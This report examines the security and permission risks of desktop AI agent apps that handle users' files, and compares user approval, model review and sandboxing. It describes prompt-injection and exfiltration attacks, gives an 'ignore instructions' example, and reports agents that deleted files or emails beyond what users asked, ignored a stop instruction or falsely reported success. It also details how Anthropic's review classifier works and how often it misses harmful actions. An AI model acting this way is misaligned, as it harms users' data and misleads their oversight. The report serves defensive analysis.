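# Security and permission risks of consumer apps for AI agents with file access

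## How desktop apps give ordinary users agents that handle files

A desktop agent app connects a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to the files and programs on a person's own computer. The user writes a request in ordinary language, and the app carries it out by opening, editing, moving and sometimes deleting files. Programmers had such tools first, mostly in the terminal, a text-only window for typing commands. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta offered similar tools with buttons and menus to people who have never opened a terminal. These users now have to decide which folders an app may access and which of its actions need their approval, and they may never have had to think about either before.

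### One request, from sentence to file

A user might ask a desktop app to "tidy my desktop". Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026) lists cleaning up a desktop among Anthropic's own examples. The app handles the request with an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. The model produces only text, which cannot move a file, so a second piece of software, the harness, runs the model's actions and applies the permission rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange between model and harness as a loop, and a tidying job goes through that loop many times.

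Before the user types anything, the app needs a folder grant, which is permission to work in a folder the user has chosen, in this case the Desktop. The operating system may add its own check. Shivam explains in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (2026) that macOS lets the user switch access to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders on or off for each application. A broader permission, Full Disk Access, gives an application access to nearly all the data on the machine.

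The harness then sends the sentence to the model, along with descriptions of the tools the model may use. Some are built-in tools for common operations such as listing a folder or reading a file. There is usually also a shell tool, which runs shell commands. These are text instructions to the operating system that can read, change or delete any file the account running them is allowed to access. The choice of tools already acts as a permission, because if the harness offers no way to write, the agent cannot rename a file, whatever the model outputs.

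The model responds with a tool call, which is a single action for the harness to run. The first call will probably list what is on the desktop. The harness checks the call against permissions that the user or the maker has set in advance, which allow each kind of action, require the user's approval or forbid it. Reading rarely requires approval. In all six coding harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, the built-in tools can by default read files inside the working folder without approval, and in three of them (Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor) they can also write there without it.

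The model receives a list of, say, eighty file names, many of them useless for sorting, such as scan_0043.pdf and Untitled 7, so it opens a few of the files. At this point data leaves the computer. Any local file that Claude opens in a current Cowork session goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says that messages and task context may be sent to the cloud even when the work runs locally. A user who only wanted to tidy their desktop may not have realized that this could send a passport scan to a company's servers.

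An agent that reads files is exposed to prompt injection, which is text in a file, message or web page that the agent treats as an instruction, although the user never gave it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one email contains an instruction to ignore the agent's existing instructions and transfer $1,000. On a desktop, the text could be hidden in a downloaded PDF. If it caused the agent to upload the user's passport scan to a web address, that would be exfiltration, the transfer of a user's data to someone who should not have it. According to Anthropic, an attack works only if the agent can both read material from outside the sources the user trusts and take actions that could harm the user. A desktop with a few downloads on it meets the first condition without anyone noticing.

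To make changes, the model might request a new folder and then one shell command that moves every image into it. A standing rule can allow or block the command. The harness can also show a permission prompt, which lets the user allow or deny the action while the agent waits, or it can pass the decision to a model, which is called auto-review. If the user has switched on an auto-approve mode, actions run with neither a prompt nor a review. There may also be a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and network addresses a program can reach and can stop a command that the harness allowed.

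Moving files is usually harmless, but the standard move command on a Mac overwrites a file of the same name at the destination without warning, so gathering two different files called invoice.pdf into one folder can leave the user with only one of them. Deletion is a more obvious risk. The model may classify old installers and near-identical screenshots as clutter and request their deletion, but an instruction to "tidy" doesn't make clear whether the user wants them deleted. If the user doesn't, the deletion is overreach, meaning an agent's action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Files deleted by shell command also normally skip the Trash.

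After each action, the harness returns the result to the model, which makes another call or stops. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can run to hundreds of rounds. If the system has held the changes back or kept the earlier versions, the user can also give or refuse permission at the end, by accepting the new desktop or restoring the old one. Otherwise, the user has only the model's own summary to go on. In one of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and right afterward announced that no problems had occurred.

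### What changes when the terminal goes away

People without technical jobs were using AI agents to handle files before the desktop apps existed. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports that after Anthropic released Claude Code, its terminal tool for programmers, in 2025, a surprising number of them used it to organise folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas. Others found the terminal opaque. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch post for its desktop agent, gives a similar history as the reason for building a simpler tool.

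To use a command-line agent, people had to install it, start it in the right directory and edit a configuration file. These steps probably kept out anyone who had no idea what a command is. Desktop apps replace them with a download, a sign-in and a folder picker like the one that opens a document. The underlying agent hardly changes, so newcomers get roughly the same capabilities the experts had. Anthropic describes Cowork as built on the foundations of Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison, who had early access to OpenAI's equivalent, described it in *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) as a nice interface over the capabilities of the existing command-line agent.

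Anthropic tells Cowork users that they shouldn't expect to validate every command. It asks them to watch for unexpected patterns instead, such as files or websites they never mentioned, or a task that keeps growing. This may be the only workable advice for someone who cannot read a shell command, but users following it judge where a task is heading instead of examining what each action will do.

The names of Cowork's three approval modes can also confuse newcomers. "Manually approve" produces permission prompts. "Automatically approve" is what this report calls auto-review, because Claude checks each action for safety before it runs, but a newcomer could easily think it means that nobody checks anything. "Skip all approvals" is the auto-approve mode, where nothing checks the actions, although Anthropic says that Claude still asks before permanently deleting files in any mode.

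The apps can also reach data outside the folder the user chose. Connectors, which OpenAI calls plugins, link the agent to outside accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) lists Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive, SharePoint, email and calendars. An agent with folder access and a mail connector can read private documents and, if the connector can send mail, send them out. The user may have approved the folder access and the connector months apart, for unrelated reasons. Some extensions run on the user's computer, and Anthropic warns that these have the same permissions as any other program.

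Scheduled tasks run without the user present. Cowork's run in the cloud even when the computer is off, but they can reach local folders only while the desktop app is open. Anthropic advises starting with low-risk jobs such as summaries and keeping sensitive files out of scheduled tasks. OpenAI also lets subscribers on most paid plans set a task to start on an event, such as a new Gmail message, so a stranger can start an agent by emailing its owner. The risk to local files is limited because users create these triggers on the web or on a phone, where Work cannot directly reach files on the computer.

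Screen control is the broadest of the additions. The agent takes screenshots, clicks and types. Cowork asks permission before it uses each application, but once it has permission, the checks that govern its file tools no longer apply. Anthropic says there is no sandbox between Claude and what is on the screen. If Claude clicks a link in a permitted app, the link will open even if it leads to an app the user never approved. In principle, an agent that can operate the file manager could reach folders the user never connected.

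### The products, their dates and the access they request

Anthropic launched Cowork on January 12, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Cowork is a more accessible version of Claude Code* (2026). It was a research preview for the Mac, available only to subscribers on Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026). According to dated updates on Anthropic's launch post, access expanded to Pro subscribers on January 16, Team and Enterprise plans on January 23, and Windows on February 10. Anthropic aimed the product at "anyone—not just developers". Users choose a folder in which Claude can read, edit and create files. In the launch post, Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to and might misinterpret instructions.

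From October 6, 2026, new Cowork tasks on Pro and Max plans run on Anthropic's servers and reach connected folders through the desktop app. Tasks that users had already started on their own computers keep running there. Anthropic is also merging Cowork with ordinary chat. According to Anthropic, Claude decides in the merged version whether a request calls for a quick answer or a task. A user who has connected a folder could then start an agent without selecting one from a menu.

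OpenAI started with a tool for programmers. It first released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). The Mac app followed on February 2, 2026 and the Windows version on March 4. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) is written for developers and presents the app as a way to run several coding agents at once. By default, the agents could edit files only in the folder or code branch where they were working, and had to ask before running commands that needed elevated permissions, such as network access.

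On July 9, 2026, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app for Mac and Windows. It added Work, an agent for research, documents, spreadsheets and presentations, alongside Codex and made both available on every plan, including the free one. OpenAI had let free accounts use Codex for a limited time in February, but this was a general release to people who know ChatGPT as a place to ask questions. Work on the desktop prompts the user to open a local folder or project, and OpenAI advises granting access only to the files the task needs. The earlier desktop app remains available as ChatGPT Classic. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* says new agent features may appear only in the new app, so two people with ChatGPT on their computers may have different agent features.

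*Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of press reports, covers two Mac apps from Meta that are easy to confuse. The Meta AI app, released on August 19, 2026, is an assistant mainly for businesses and people who publish on Facebook and Instagram, and it can view a part of the screen that the user shares. Muse for Mac, which TechCrunch reported on September 18, is an agent for the general public that works with files, Messages, Calendar, Notes and Mail. Meta had introduced Muse in the United States days earlier as a free personal agent on phones and the web, according to Fast Company Middle East.

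Muse requests much broader access than a single folder. According to Business Today's *From files to emails, here's how Meta Muse AI turns your MacBook*, Meta says that computer access is opt-in and Full Disk Access is optional. Digital Trends' *Meta's new AI agent can now get things done across your Mac* adds that Muse asks for confirmation before it deletes a file or sends a message. However, Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* notes that desktop clients such as OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access.

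OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had already gone viral by the start of February, according to *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026). By October, its Windows client had a setup process with three profiles, which Shivam describes. Read-only lets the agent see the screen and device information but not run commands. Standard adds running commands and editing files, and Full access adds the camera, location and browser control. Users can then adjust individual capabilities, for example by always allowing location access but requiring a prompt before every screen capture. The permissions mostly limit the kinds of actions the agent can take, rather than where it can take them. The setup has no stated audience, but choosing a profile based on whether it allows "running commands" suits an enthusiast better than someone who wants a neater desktop.

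John Gruber, a writer on Apple software whom Tsai quotes, points out that the Meta AI, ChatGPT and Claude apps for the Mac are all absent from Apple's App Store. He attributes this to how many of their functions the store's mandatory sandbox would forbid. Users install the apps from the makers' own sites, without that restriction.

### Who uses these apps, and for what

Nearly everything known about the users comes from the companies that sell the apps, and most of it concerns Codex. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), published on June 2, reported more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when the desktop app launched. Knowledge workers, which OpenAI defines as people using Codex for work other than software development, made up about 20 percent. People using it for personal purposes, such as hobbies, study and household finances, made up a little over 5 percent.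 Both groups were growing at least three times as fast as developers. In July OpenAI said more than a million people were using Codex for work outside software, which is consistent with the June figures. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) relied on OpenAI for the June figures.

The paper by Johnston and colleagues describes how OpenAI arrives at such categories. All its authors are affiliated with OpenAI, including two professors at outside universities who worked on it as paid contractors. An automated classifier labels each request, and each user gets the label that appears most often over 30 days. The label is therefore based on a user's requests rather than their training, so a shop owner who has Codex build a stock-keeping app counts as a developer, and an engineer who mostly has it write memos does not. The researchers compared the labels with job titles for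 a small sample of employees and found over 90 percent agreement for engineers and for sales staff. This supports the labels for people whose requests match their jobs, but is much less reassuring about their accuracy for self-taught users at home.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, presumably from a small base. Even so, fewer than 1 percent of individual account holders active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the 28 days before mid-June, against 17.3 percent of users on business plans. These figures cover Codex everywhere it runs, including the terminal, so they don't isolate the desktop app. They also stop about a month before OpenAI offered Work to every free account. The share of individual account holders using Codex is very likely higher now,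 but how much higher is unknown.

Each week, 72 percent of the knowledge workers who use Codex have it produce documents, images, spreadsheets and the like. But 46 percent also have it write code, and 47 percent use it for what OpenAI calls engineering operations. OpenAI presents this as people reaching beyond their formal roles. Because these users aren't developers, many of them are probably running code they would struggle to check.

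Users are giving agents longer jobs. In December 2025, 35.4 percent of individual Codex users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person an hour or more. In May 2026, 70.2 percent did. For eight-hour requests, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. These figures are rough because Johnston and colleagues drew them from a 0.1 percent sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. Longer jobs generally involve more tool calls for every sentence the user types, so there are more chances for one to go wrong unnoticed.

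It is less clear how many users run several agents at once, because two OpenAI documents from the same month disagree. OpenAI's June report says that roughly half of users have more than one task running at some point during the day. Johnston and colleagues found that 63.9 percent of individual users and 67.4 percent of business users never ran two at once in a whole week. Their paper counts only overlaps of more than 30 seconds in separate threads, which may explain part of the gap. Because the paper states its definition, its lower estimate of simultaneous use is safer to use.

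Less data is available on Cowork. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* reports that software development is a small share of its use and that even developers use it mainly for the communication around their work. Among the smaller categories, The Decoder lists sales operations at 4 percent, personal assistance at 3.8 percent and education at 2.4 percent. This suggests that people use Cowork far more for office work than for household tasks. However, these figures are shares of activity, and there seems to be no public count of users.

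There appear to be no public usage figures for Muse on the Mac or OpenClaw's desktop client, so the number of people without technical training who have given an agent access to their files is unknown. The closest thing to an estimate is OpenAI's figure of one million users, but outsiders can't tell how many of them could read a shell command.

### Four views on what should protect them

The tidying job passed several points where someone or something could have stopped a bad action. People who build and study these systems disagree about which of those points to rely on most.

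One view relies on the user's approval, through prompts and standing rules, because only the user knows what a request to "tidy" was supposed to mean. But frequent prompts wear people down, and Zhong and colleagues describe users who end up approving everything blindly. A second view therefore favors review by another model, which can check every action without fatigue. A third camp expects both people and models to miss things, so it wants to confine the agent and make its changes reversible so that mistakes do little harm. The fourth view is that the operating system, rather than the app, should control what an agent can access. Apple moved in this direction when it announced that Full Disk Access would in future require "very explicit user action", as Engadget reports.

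An app can combine several protections, as Cowork already does with prompts, model review and an isolated environment in the cloud. People disagree about which protection users who cannot read the commands should be able to rely on when the others fail.

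## The case for letting users approve each action or set rules

One argument for user control is that two people can give an agent the same instruction and want different things done. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a company that stops its agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognized airlines. The rule would hinder a customer who books through a specialist travel service, yet it would still let the agent send airlines the details of a customer who never wants them shared. No single rule suits both customers, so Michael and Roesner want users to be able to set their own.

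Whether an agent should take an action sometimes depends on facts that only the user knows. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, give the example of an agent that manages an inbox and receives a request for the details of a family reunion from someone who may or may not be a relative. A security filter might find nothing wrong with the message, but the user probably knows at once whether the sender is a cousin. On a desktop, three near-identical photos of a dented car look like clutter to a model, but the user may be keeping all three for an insurance claim.

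Users also have a good claim to the final decision over what an agent does because they bear the loss when it goes wrong. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including the messages it sends, the purchases it makes, the data it changes and whatever its scheduled tasks do. If an agent deletes a user's only copy of a lease, the user has to contact the landlord for a replacement, while the vendor loses very little.

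A permission prompt also lets the user stop an action before it happens. An undo feature can restore a file that the agent moved, but it doesn't help once a passport scan has reached a stranger. Brigham and colleagues invoke two old principles of computer security, complete mediation (checking every access to every object) and least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs for the job). They add that the number of decisions makes both hard to achieve with agents.

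In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call permissions indispensable for meaningful user control, although they think conventional permission systems suit agents badly. These three papers are not fully independent, since Franziska Roesner is an author of all of them and the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab lists them among its own projects in *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*.

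*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depended on the scope of the access, the risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether an action matched what they wanted, and whether they could undo it and work out afterwards what had happened. People who don't work with software may weigh these things differently.

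### Approving once, for a session or in advance

Permissions can last for different lengths of time. Approving once covers a single action, such as sending one email, and the next email needs a new approval. Approving for the session covers a kind of action until the task ends, so the user doesn't have to answer eighty prompts to move eighty files. A standing rule applies across sessions and decides in advance whether an action is allowed. Users can also revoke a permission they gave earlier. Longer permissions mean fewer prompts, but users know less about the actions they are permitting.

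Cowork combines standing rules with three approval modes, called Manual, Auto and Skip for short. Users can choose a rule for each tool in a connector, and the rule's effect depends on the mode. The table is based on Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* as of late November 2026.

| Rule for the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, but a tool that the connector marks as destructive still gets a check or a prompt | Runs |
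| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags a risk | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Denied | Denied | Denied |

Someone who chooses "Needs approval" for their email tool and works in Auto may never see a prompt, because a model decides whether each action looks risky. Michael and Roesner had already seen the Claude chatbot skip the prompt under this setting, when users had no way to require one. Anthropic is gradually introducing "Always ask", which lets users require a prompt, but only for the tool they pick. Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking. If the user later chooses "Always allow" for the original tool in a chat or on a phone, that overrides "Always ask".

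Written instructions are a weaker control than rules enforced by the harness, because they work only if the model follows them. Cowork users can write global instructions for every session, which Anthropic suggests using for things like tone and output format, and further instructions for a particular folder. Claude can update the folder instructions itself during a session, so they are a poor place for a rule meant to restrain it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode, including the one that bypasses prompts.

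Many people will probably keep the default setting. In Anthropic's merged version of chat and Cowork, Auto is becoming the default on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise plans generally start in Manual. People who last chose Manual stay in it. Home users will therefore see fewer prompts by default than employees of large companies, who are more likely to have an IT department to help them. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, advertises that "Claude asks before acting", but the small print below tells users to enable permission settings to get this behavior.

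When Michael and Roesner tried Codex, model review was off by default, so the user answered any prompts. Muse also leaves decisions about deletions and outgoing messages to the user.

### What users could control in five commercial agents

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five agents using new accounts in clean environments: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents a local folder. They requested tasks that the permissions should allow, repeated them under each available setting, then withdrew the permissions and tried again. They repeated the tests that gave surprising results. Because all five products are closed-source, they could observe what a careful user would see but couldn't determine how the software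 reached its decisions.

How much control a user had over ChatGPT's actions depended on the mode, even within one account. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to switch the prompts off or approve actions in advance. Agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and ChatGPT freely opened Gmail there, although it needed permission to do so in chat.

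Cowork made permission hard to take back. Michael and Roesner found no way inside the app to withdraw Claude's access once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. The deletion prompt implied that starting a new task would end the permission. New tasks did start without it, but the old task stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when the researchers reopened it. As far as they could tell, the user could revoke access permanently only through the operating system, if it offered such a control, or by uninstalling the app.

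In the walkthrough, Cowork requested permission to delete files in the folder, so a user who clicked "Allow" to delete one old installer seems to have permitted later deletions in that task too. A forgotten task is less dangerous, because someone has to reopen it before the old permission matters.

Both companies have since changed their products. OpenAI replaced its desktop app on July 9, so the findings on ChatGPT and Codex are best treated as describing the early June versions. They don't show what permissions Work requires or whether agent mode still lacks permission settings.

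The finding on Cowork has more recent support, even though Anthropic moved new tasks on Pro and Max plans to its servers in October. Its help pages from late October and late November explain what Claude can do in connected folders and how to delete a task. They describe no way to disconnect a folder, though one may exist. Anthropic advises people whose employer manages their computer to review the access they have granted, but doesn't explain where. Deleting the old task may remove its permissions, although Anthropic doesn't describe deletion as a way to revoke them. Closing the desktop app cuts a cloud session off from local files while the app is closed.

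An organization's administrators can also limit which folders users may attach to a session in one edition of Claude Desktop, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*. This limit applies before anyone has to answer a prompt or remember to revoke a permission, but most home users have no administrator to set one.

### What 21 research proposals offer instead

Researchers are trying to give users control without constant prompts. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026: eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints and one open-source system. They began with 30 and dropped those that covered only standalone models, applied one policy to all users or described no concrete system. For each remaining proposal, they recorded which threats it addresses, how users state rules, how the system turns those statements into internal rules, and how it catches violations while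 the agent runs.

A user might want to tell an agent never to email their tax documents. Six of the proposals let people write such a rule in plain language. In five others, the user writes nothing, and a model predicts suitable rules from the request and its context. Some offer a fixed list of choices, such as "Always", "Once" and "Never", and a system called AgentSpec accepts program code. When a rule is in plain language, a model often determines what counts as a tax document. Once the agent is running, a model or ordinary code checks each action against the rule.

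Twelve of the 21 systems prioritize low effort for the user. Eleven use formal rules, which have a precise notation and a fixed meaning. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same result. By Michael and Roesner's count, no system fully achieves all three.

The likely reason is that the aims conflict. Precise rules take skill to write, so a designer who wants to spare users that work usually has a model guess or translate what they meant, and the model can get it wrong. *AC4A* (2026), a system by Reshabh Sharma and Dan Grossman, is one of the two that come closest. A user can type "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", and a model turns this into a permission that the user can check and edit. But Sharma and Grossman don't define a complete formal system, and enforcement relies on functions from third-party tools, which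 may use AI themselves. The other, Prudentia, has formal rules and deterministic enforcement but demands too much of the user because it relies on prompts.

Michael and Roesner list FORGE, which uses AI to compile a user's policy into formal rules, under all three aims, but they don't explain why it falls short. They think someone could build a system with all three, since several proposals already combine two.

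Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Another two update their rules each time the user allows or denies an action, but the user cannot prevent or reverse the updates. Commercial agents generally do better, despite Cowork's problem with folders. Revocation can also fail without the user noticing. In AC4A, removing one permission may leave the access in place because an overlapping permission still covers it.

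The case for user control has a serious gap if users can't revoke permissions. People often learn what a permission meant only after the agent has used it, and if they can't revoke it then, they have less control than the original prompt suggested.

### Rules that fit one case and fail in a later one

Brigham and colleagues built Janus to compare ways of dividing permission decisions between the user and the system. They tested six designs, called permission assistants, in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. They found that user input was critical and could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that help from a model could make the decisions less demanding. No design did best in every context, and the researchers concluded that designers must allow for users who tire of answering.

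One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, which reduces prompts because the user doesn't have to answer again for similar cases. But as Yan summarizes the result, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Suppose a user lets an agent delete an old screenshot, and the assistant records a permission to delete old screenshots. A month later, that rule would let the agent delete a screenshot that is the only proof of a payment. The user's original answer was right, and the mistake was extending it to a file they hadn't considered.

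The users in Janus were simulated, so the experiment can show how such a rule fails but not how often real people would adopt one. They may be wary of committing to a rule. When Yan asked people without a software background to set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. This avoids an overbroad rule but brings back most of the prompts that the rules were meant to replace.

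### What the prompts don't cover

Even a user who reads every prompt carefully will miss some of what an agent does. Screen control is the clearest case because, as Anthropic warns, it bypasses the permission checks on other Cowork tools. Once a user approves a mail program, Claude could read one message or delete a year's correspondence. Anthropic's help pages don't explain how the deletion prompt would work if Claude emptied the Trash by clicking on it.

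By late November, according to Anthropic, the automated check in Auto mode had access to the latest screenshot when Claude used the computer. This suggests that a model now reviews at least some on-screen actions. Users still can't approve or reject each click, and Anthropic's main advice is to block sensitive apps such as banking and healthcare portals.

Other gaps arise because the rules treat the agent's abilities separately. Users can restrict which internet addresses Claude's code may contact, but the restriction doesn't cover web searches, page fetching or connectors, so some users may wrongly believe they have limited Claude to a few trusted sites. Data can also move between programs that the user approved separately. With Anthropic's add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint, Claude might copy a chart from a spreadsheet into a presentation without being explicitly told to. A user who approved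 both programs may never have considered whether the spreadsheet's figures belonged in the presentation.

Scheduled tasks create a different problem, since nobody may be there to approve an action. If a task needs a tool that the user has set to "Always ask", it may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. The user can avoid this by choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks, but that gives lasting permission to the kind of task the user is least likely to watch.

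Permission to read a file can also give the company that runs the model access to its contents. Once Claude has opened a file and its contents have gone to Anthropic, asking the user to approve the agent's next action cannot keep that data on the user's computer. Of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey, only GAAP addresses the possibility that users want to keep data from the agent's provider.

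### How much responsibility users should carry

Two days after Cowork's launch, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated an attack that sent a user's file to a stranger without any request for approval. PromptArmor criticized Anthropic for telling users to avoid granting access to sensitive files while encouraging them to let Cowork organize their desktops. It also quoted Simon Willison's objection to Anthropic's advice: "I do not think it is fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection.

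Willison (2026) wrote on launch day, in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, that Claude Code could already help with almost any computer task, "provided you know what you're doing with it". Many people new to Cowork may not meet that condition.

Anthropic's safety page still included both pieces of advice in late October 2026, and its example of files to keep away from Claude was financial documents. On its getting-started page, as of November, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to organize a Downloads folder, turn receipts into an expense report and look for patterns in personal journals. Receipts ordinarily count as financial documents. A Downloads folder may well contain bank statements and medical letters, and people often want help with one because they no longer know what is in it. To follow the safety advice, they would have to do much of the sorting themselves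 first.

Organizations pass the same responsibility on to their members. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* (August 2026) repeats much of Anthropic's advice and reminds people at the university that they are responsible for anything Claude does on their behalf. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) likewise concluded when Cowork launched that Anthropic had put much of the responsibility for secure use on users.

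Anthropic replies that users choose what Claude can reach and that their vigilance is only one of several protections. It trains Claude to recognize and refuse malicious instructions, scans untrusted content for them, and runs Claude's code in an isolated environment. In Auto mode, it also screens actions before they run. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk after PromptArmor's disclosure and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access. Anthropic still warns that the chance of an attack is "still non-zero" and that no mode replaces the user's judgment. To reduce the risk, it recommends a separate working folder, backups of important files, and Manual mode for tasks that would be hard to undo.

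The reply works better for some of the advice than for the rest. Keeping tax returns out of a folder takes effort but no technical knowledge, and a separate working folder makes it manageable. For example, someone who wants an expense report can copy the receipts into a new folder and connect only that folder, which at least limits the files a mistake can affect. This doesn't help someone who wants their Downloads folder sorted. It is hard to see how Anthropic can recommend both that use and the safety advice without explaining how to reconcile them.

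Users can judge whether they want a photo deleted or a message sent, provided the approval prompt describes the action in words they understand. It is much less reasonable to expect them to notice prompt injection. An attacker can change what the agent is trying to do by hiding instructions in a document where the user never sees them, and the resulting commands may mean nothing to someone who has never used a terminal. Protection against prompt injection therefore has to come from somewhere else.

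## The case for letting a second model review actions

Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 percent. If people approve nearly everything, the prompts stop very little. A second model that checks every action could let the routine ones through and save the user's attention for the doubtful ones. It can also interpret shell commands that mean nothing to a newcomer, without the boredom a person would feel after the first hundred.

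An acceptance rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless, though. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user would accept 97, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It points out that users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, which makes the two rates hard to compare. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which auto-review blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

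Many users also turn off some or all of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the harness to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of the active terminal users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of those rules would let almost anything run. These users have already given up careful reading, so a reviewing model does not replace it. Most of them are presumably programmers, but a newcomer who can't read the commands has even less reason to study each prompt.

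### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode, a form of auto-review, as a research preview on March 24, 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes. Two incidents in the company's internal log involved agents that were trying to help. One misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared code project. The other uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

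Many actions never reach the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Reading and searching files needs no review, nor does anything a narrow standing rule allows. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code. Edits to files inside the project folder also go unreviewed, on the reasoning that programmers can inspect them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of their work. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

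In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's commentary so that it couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved. It also removed the contents of files and web pages, because that is where prompt injections would appear. A separate check scanned those contents before they reached the agent and added a warning if they looked like an attack.

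Such a short input leaves out useful context. In the tidying job, the classifier would receive the words "tidy my desktop" and a command to delete scan_0043.pdf, but nothing to indicate that the file is a passport. Anthropic has since added some context to the input, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard changes that version control hasn't recorded.

The classifier first gives a single yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to err toward blocking. Unflagged actions run, and a second stage reviews the flagged ones using the same input and step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms.

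More than twenty default rules block actions such as irreversible destruction, sending data to outsiders, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The classifier then applies a few exceptions and considers what the user authorized, which it has instructions to interpret narrowly. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. By August, Anthropic had also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or passwords to an external destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

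When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route, though it may ask the user instead. The harness itself prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This doesn't quite match the argument for review, because the user mostly hears about jobs where the agent is stuck, and never about a doubtful action that the classifier wrongly allowed.

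### What the reviewer missed in Anthropic's tests

For its March post, Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, a small set of real cases of overreach, and artificial attempts to send data out.

| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
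| Attempts to send data out missed, of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product pleasant to use by reducing mistaken blocks, but it also lets more harm through. At these rates, a job with 500 harmless actions would have about two mistaken blocks instead of more than forty. The share of overeager actions that get past the classifier rises from 6.6 to 17 percent.

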